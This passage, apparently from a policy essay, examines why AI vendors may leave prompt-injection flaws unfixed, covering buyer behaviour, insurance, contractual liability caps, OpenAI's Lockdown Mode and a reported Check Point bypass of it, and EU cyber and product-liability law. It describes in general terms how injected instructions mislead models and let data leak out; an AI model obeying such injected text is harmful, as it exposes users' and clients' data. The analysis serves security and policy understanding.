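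Public examples of a business leaving an AI vendor over a known but unexploited flaw are hard to find. Customers who quietly decline to renew a contract leave no public record, so some vendors may have lost more sales than outsiders can see. But customers notice a theft much more easily than a flaw that has stayed open for six months, and the cases of Drift, Binance and JPMorgan's suppliers all involved break-ins. Customers who react only to thefts give a vendor no reason to fix a flaw it expects nobody to exploit.

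Many buyers don't check whether the products they use are secure. Most businesses in Cobalt's survey used vendors' tools without proof of security testing, and CeFPro Connect cites a BlueVoyant survey in which nearly two-thirds of UK businesses did not make managing suppliers' cyber risks a priority. Buyers are also in a hurry. Lagonsin reports that the share of security professionals who felt able to keep up with the adoption of AI fell from 64% to 51% in a year, yet almost all of their organisations were adding AI features. A security officer who wants to wait for a repair may have to overrule colleagues who want the product this month, in which case the pressure to neglect security comes partly from the customer.

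Buyers are spending more on their own protection. In the Cobalt survey, a third of organisations reported significant growth in their security budgets and half reported smaller increases. Cobalt's Ollmann advised them to find flaws before their vendors do and block the affected software's access to data, because vendors' fixes "often come too late". This is sensible advice for a single buyer, but it means that each buyer pays to guard against a flaw the vendor could repair once for everybody, and the vendor is under less pressure to repair it because fewer attacks succeed.

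Insurers could do some of the checking. The insurer Resilience traced 31% of cyber insurance claims in 2024 to risks from third parties such as suppliers, according to CeFPro Connect. An insurer that handles hundreds of claims can learn which products cause losses and charge more to cover them or exclude them from the policy. Buyers can then learn something about the security of different assistants by comparing premiums, without testing the products themselves. But the customer pays the premium, so it affects the vendor only if customers switch or demand a discount. If insurance covers every product at the same price, buyers have less reason to worry about choosing an insecure one.

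Contracts can also shield the vendor from losses. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. If a customer that pays $500,000 a year loses $20 million in a theft, such a cap lets it recover at most 2.5% of its loss, even if it proves that the vendor knew about the flaw. A very large customer may negotiate a higher cap, but a small one has to accept the standard terms. People whose records are stolen from a customer's files have no contract with the vendor.

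JPMorgan protects itself in much the same way. It wants its software suppliers to take more responsibility, but according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it leaves its own customers to bear losses from AI agents. Each company in the chain has a reason to pass the loss on, and the loss tends to fall on whoever has the least bargaining power.

### Lockdown Mode and other security for sale

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the clearest sign that demand from businesses can lead a vendor to build better protection. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. The mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and switches off agent mode and Deep Research, which compiles reports from the web. ChatGPT also can't display images from the web or download files for analysis. An injected instruction can still mislead the model, but the model has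 fewer ways to send data out.

These limits work through ordinary software, as David C recommends. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company disabled some features entirely where it could not give strong guarantees. OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode to personal accounts on 4 June, almost four months after the first organisations received it. This order fits the enterprise argument, though OpenAI may also have wanted to test the mode first with administrators who could report problems. The release compares well with Microsoft's practice of providing detailed security logs only with more expensive licences.

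Lockdown Mode is optional, and OpenAI says it "is not necessary for most users". That may well be right if few people are likely to be attacked, because the mode disables some of the features users value most. OpenAI would also find it hard to sell an agent that is off by default. So it leaves the features on, labels some of them "Elevated Risk", and acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks.

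Letting users choose works well when they bear the consequences. But suppose Lockdown Mode would cost an accountant $300 a year in lost convenience, and would prevent $100 of expected harm to the accountant and $400 to clients whose records are in the account (these figures are invented). The accountant would sensibly leave it off, although turning it on would make the accountant and clients $200 better off in total. A business administrator can impose the mode on employees, which helps if the business takes its clients' losses seriously, but nobody can impose it on a self-employed accountant.

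The protection is also incomplete in some of the places where businesses have most to lose. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says the mode does not affect network access in Codex. On personal accounts it blocks live access to connected services, but in workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which apps stay on. This makes sense because some companies cannot work without those apps. But administrators must then judge whether an attacker could see the result of each action an app can take, which is difficult even for a security specialist.

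Check Point found a way around the mode, and OpenAI fixed the weakness in September. The bypass shows why buyers should not treat the mode as a guarantee, and OpenAI's help page does not describe it as one. The Hacker News says the mode was introduced in June, but organisations had used it since February, so the product they bought could have had the weakness for up to seven months.

Vendors also use security to sell their models. OpenAI says that its business plans offer "enterprise-grade data security", a phrase too vague for a buyer to check. Anthropic's published attack rates are more useful because buyers can use them to compare models and rivals can try to beat them, although a vendor can still choose a test in which its own product does well. Customers can't learn from either kind of claim how long a vendor takes to fix a reported flaw. A vendor could publish that figure without revealing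 any unfixed flaws.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in making vendors responsible for insecure software, but its main rules are only starting to apply:

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | What it does | Main gap for AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | In force since 11 September 2026 | Makes vendors report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Usually leaves out services used only through a browser |
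| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Apply from 11 December 2027 | Make vendors assess risks and repair flaws for at least five years in most cases | The same |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after 8 December 2026 | Makes vendors pay for harm from defective software without proof of fault | Does not cover purely financial losses |
| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn as a proposal | Nothing | Lawmakers disagree about a replacement |

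The Cyber Resilience Act requires a company to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The company must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Jones Day (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market.

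In *Get Ready* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects that these reports may increase the pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell their customers. This is plausible, because a company that has reported an attack to a regulator can hardly claim later that it did not know. But the duty begins only when there is reliable evidence of an attack, so it would not have applied to Cursor's flaw while Mindgard waited, unless criminals were using it. The duty also gives vendors a reason not to look for attacks, because those that seldom look will have less to report.

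The Act's scope suits some AI companies better than others. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarizes the Commission's July guidance, says the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that runs remotely. The law firm CMS gives a web app that people open only in a browser as an example of software outside the Act. ChatGPT in a browser would therefore seem to be exempt, while coding tools that programmers install, such as Cursor, would be covered. If an installed product needs the vendor's servers to perform one of its functions, the Act treats those servers as part of the product. A vendor could therefore have to report an attack on its desktop app but not a similar attack on its website.

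The duties that begin in December 2027 are more demanding. According to Orrick, the guidance tells companies to judge risks by whether the product reaches an appropriate level of security, not by "internal risk tolerance, commercial strategy, or cost considerations". If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the company may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For prompt injection, this would mean a vendor could not justify a dangerous feature merely by saying that no complete remedy exists.

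This standard could be stricter than the public interest requires, because it leaves out the drawbacks of a restriction. But the guidance allows some risk to remain, so vendors don't have to fix every trivial flaw. The guidance isn't legally binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to look to it. How strict the Act is will depend on what level of security they accept as appropriate for an AI agent, which they don't need to decide for more than a year.

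The new Product Liability Directive comes closer to making vendors pay for neglect. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and Reed Smith notes that, after a small correction to the text, it covers products placed on the market after 8 December. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but Jones Day (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. AI companies change their products so often that many could soon be covered by the new rules.

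Reed Smith says in another alert that failing to provide security updates can count as a defect, and that a company cannot exclude this liability by contract. According to Covington (2025), victims can claim for psychological harm and for damage to property of any value. ActuIA adds that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable too. A company that puts its name on another vendor's technology therefore has a new reason to ask that vendor about unfixed flaws.

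But the Directive covers harm to people, not lost money, as ActuIA explains. A company whose sales records leak through an assistant will mostly lose money, so it has to rely on its contract or on other national law, which the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves in place. The enterprise argument depends on businesses being the customers best able to sue. But the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page describes the right to compensation as one for consumers, who get the stronger new protection, while a business may still be bound by the liability cap in its contract.

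The AI Liability Directive, now withdrawn, was meant to make claims over AI easier. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by its withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. One gap is how to assign responsibility when several companies help to supply one AI system. Jahangir also asks whether regulators have the resources to enforce the EU's AI Act. The Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist manipulation by attackers, but ordinary office assistants and coding tools will usually fall outside that class.

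Lawmakers who normally vote together are now divided over reviving the liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in a house. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that new technology deserves special leniency, but the Product Liability Directive already covers the injuries and property damage that an exploding charger causes. It is harder for lawmakers to decide who should pay when a flaw in an AI product exposes a business's secrets.
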